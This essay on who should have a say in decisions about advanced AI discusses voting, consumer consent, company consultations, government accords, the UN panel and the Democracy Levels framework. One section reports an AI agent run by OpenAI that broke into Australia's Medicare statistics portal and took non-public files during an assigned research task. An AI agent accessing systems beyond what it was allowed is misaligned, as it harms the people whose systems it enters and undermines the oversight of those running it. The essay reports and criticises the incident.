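Within one country, there is a good argument for leaving decisions about advanced AI to elected government. In September 2026, the American vice president praised his administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. An American who thinks this reckless can vote against it, and her representatives can object for her. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

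This doesn't help the bookkeeper, since no American politician needs her vote and her own government couldn't stop a company elsewhere from training a dangerous model. She may also be unable to vote her own government out. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) gives similar reasons for not relying on governments alone, and adds that regulators often move more slowly than companies. It recommends that companies set up democratic processes too. This would help with speed and reach, but a company can usually abandon such a process more easily than a government can abandon elections.

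### Does using a product amount to consent?

Hundreds of millions of people use AI products by choice. If using a product counted as consent to its release, AI companies would have a larger mandate than almost any government.

A woman who pays for a chatbot every month presumably thinks it is worth the money, and she accepts some of the risks to herself. She also has a little influence because she can cancel. If a tenth of the subscribers left over a new policy, the managers would notice.

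But she agreed only to buy a service on terms the company wrote. She could not accept the product but reject one of its rules, and she never agreed to the next model. She may also have had less choice than it seems, for example if her employer requires her to use the product. Ovadya and colleagues point out that switching between AI systems is often difficult, especially when companies build them into devices and other services. Nor can her use authorise the release, since the company had to build and release the product before she could try it.

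More importantly, users can consent only for themselves. The bookkeeper's clients agreed to let software keep their accounts, but she didn't agree to anything, and refusing to use the software won't bring her clients back. She has less influence than a customer because she has no subscription to cancel. The same is true of an Australian who has never used ChatGPT but relies on Medicare.

Even the users' own choices may produce a result that none of them wanted. Suppose ten shopkeepers would all prefer that everyone kept their bookkeepers, but each knows she will lose customers if the others switch to cheaper software and she doesn't. All ten buy the software, and the company's sales figures would look like unanimous approval, even though every shopkeeper would have voted to keep the software out of their town.

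Ovadya and colleagues agree with libertarians that individuals should usually decide for themselves how to use AI. They make exceptions for decisions that greatly affect third parties or society as a whole, and for choices that differ from what people would want on reflection. This seems right. People's freedom to choose a product for themselves doesn't entitle them to decide what it may do to everyone else.

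### What existing arrangements allow

The main arrangements for making or influencing decisions about advanced AI differ in who can object, who has a say, and whether anything binds the companies:

| Arrangement | Who could object | Who had a say | What was binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company release decisions** | Staff, and customers by leaving | Mostly managers and owners | The law where the company operates or sells |
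| **Anthropic's consultation (2023)** | Participants, about proposed rules | About 1,000 Americans | Nothing |
| **"Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026)** | AI company staff who signed | The signatories, as petitioners | Nothing |
| **White House accord (September 2026)** | The companies and the administration | The companies and the administration | Nothing |
| **US-China dialogue** | Two governments | Two governments | No published obligation |
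| **UN panel and dialogue** | Member states and invited groups | Almost every state, plus selected experts | Nothing |

Staff are usually best placed to object to a release because they know the system. But they depend for their jobs on managers, who usually make the decision, as Saunders found at OpenAI. A board of directors can check the chief executive, but Lazar and Pascal argue that it cannot adequately represent the people whose lives AGI would transform. Those people rarely learn about a release early enough to object.

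Anthropic went further than this in 2023, when it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Ovadya and colleagues describe the participants as roughly representative of the American public. The company merged duplicate principles, changed some wording, and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the principles to train a model it released. The participants had some influence over the rules, but Anthropic decided how much. Anthropic also sells its models abroad, and a representative sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would have included only about 40 Americans.

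"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on the pace of AI development, came from inside the companies. Such a letter lets employees take their concerns to the public instead of relying on managers to pass them on, and it can prompt outsiders to ask questions they might not have thought of. But nobody has to reply to an open letter. Like the employee who raised the bookkeeper's objection for her, the signatories could speak for outsiders without giving them a say.

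The White House accord brought an elected government into the process. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the signatories as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they will aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance.

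These measures could improve openness, since an auditor may notice what the staff have missed. But each company hires its own auditor, and because the agreement is voluntary, it cannot force a company to act on what the auditor finds. Open Magazine reports that Washington is considering giving the agreement legal force, which would make it more effective but would not include anyone new in the decisions.

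The United States and China have also agreed to hold talks, which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before a summit that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He later said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the summit included this agreement, according to VOA, so other countries have no text to hold the United States and China to.

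Talks on AI between the United States and China may do more for people's safety than any public consultation, since these two countries lead AI development. But about four-fifths of the world's people live elsewhere, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that negotiates for them.

The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who report on the evidence without recommending policies, and a Global Dialogue in which governments and other groups discuss AI governance. Neither covers military uses. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 over American objections. A small country can take part without owning any data centres, but the panel and the dialogue cannot stop a company from releasing an AI system or require it to answer questions.

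So the institution that includes the most countries has no power over the companies, and those with power over them include few of the people affected. This persists because the companies and the leading states would have to give up some control to change it. They sometimes give up a little. Meta, for instance, lets its Oversight Board make binding decisions about individual posts, although Ovadya and colleagues point out that the company did not design the board to be representative.

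### A breach in Australia

People abroad got a hearing over the Medicare incident only after OpenAI had made its decisions. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned research on medicine spending to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia) and obtained non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen any patient's records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor".

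OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by writing to a public email address for security tips. Officials noticed the message the next day. On 18 September, an official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement. Documents tabled in parliament in November show that the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline). Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public later that month.

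A parliamentary committee held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, but its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.

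The hearing was open to dissent in a fairly demanding sense, because elected representatives criticised the company in public and got answers. The company said it would now notify those affected immediately, and it supported mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. The government also plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. However, no Australian had a say in how OpenAI tested its models in June, before the hearing.

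The all-affected principle does not explain the Australians' complaint very well. Hardly any of them lost anything, so if people's say should depend on how much they have at stake, the Australians were owed very little. They could object mainly because the computers were theirs, in the sense that their government ran the computers for their benefit and had not let the agent in. Someone who comes home to find that a stranger has read her bank statements has a similar complaint, even if he took nothing.

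In this case, Australians had a complaint against OpenAI for twelve weeks with no way of knowing it, and their elected government could not represent them because it didn't know either. This is a strong argument for a legal duty to report such incidents promptly, whether or not foreigners should have a vote on how companies test their models.

Australia also had advantages that many affected people lack. As a rich country with a free press, it could get a senior executive to fly in and apologise. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and a small charity among the others probably couldn't get the same response.

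### Two tests of inclusion

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 100,000 people signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

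The second condition applies to the earliest of the four decisions, before anyone has built the system. It also reverses the default that Lazar and Pascal complain about, because development has to wait if the public says nothing. But the statement doesn't specify which public must agree or how strongly. A poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released at the time found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never be built. In an August 2026 Australian survey cited by The Straits Times, 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. Neither result suggests strong buy-in, although the Australian survey was about AI in general.

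Buy-in also differs from having a say. A poll could show wide support while the company suppressed dissent, as in the imaginary world ballot where it hid its test results. The requirement of scientific consensus would help prevent this, but only if independent scientists could see the results. The signatories could make a good argument for caution, that a delay is easier to reverse than a catastrophe, but a ban would still affect people who had no say in it, such as patients who might have benefited from the technology.

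The Democracy Levels framework, which Ovadya and colleagues propose, tests how much power a decision-maker has actually given up. They illustrate it with rules on how AI may be used to persuade people:

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| **L0** | Nothing; the company writes the rules alone |
| **L1** | Gives recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| **L2** | Writes rules that take effect unless the company rejects them under criteria set in advance |
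| **L3** | Writes rules that the company cannot veto if they are feasible |
| **L4** | Does the same, and starts automatically when certain conditions arise |
| **L5** | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

They rate Anthropic's consultation as arguably a move from L0 to L1. It could have reached L2 if the company had fixed its criteria for accepting the public's principles in advance, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them. A company can be at different levels for different decisions, perhaps L2 for releases and L4 for a model's rules. These distinctions make it harder for a company to present a survey as a transfer of power.

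A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can commit a company to a bad decision if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative. They think a company has the strongest reason to give up power when its decision affects third parties, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the process. All three conditions hold when a company pursues a capability that might cause a catastrophe, but normally none do when it chooses a chatbot's tone of voice.

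However, the levels do not determine which people a process should represent. Someone chooses a population first, and then a random sample of it deliberates. The company could let 1,000 randomly chosen Californians write binding rules for a product it sells everywhere. The company would reach L3, and the process might represent California in every respect, but the bookkeeper would have no more say than she had at L0.

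The two tests can therefore give opposite results. If 80 per cent of the world's people told pollsters they supported a release, and the company then decided alone, public buy-in would be strong at L0. The Californian panel would have real power without any evidence of buy-in from the rest of the world.
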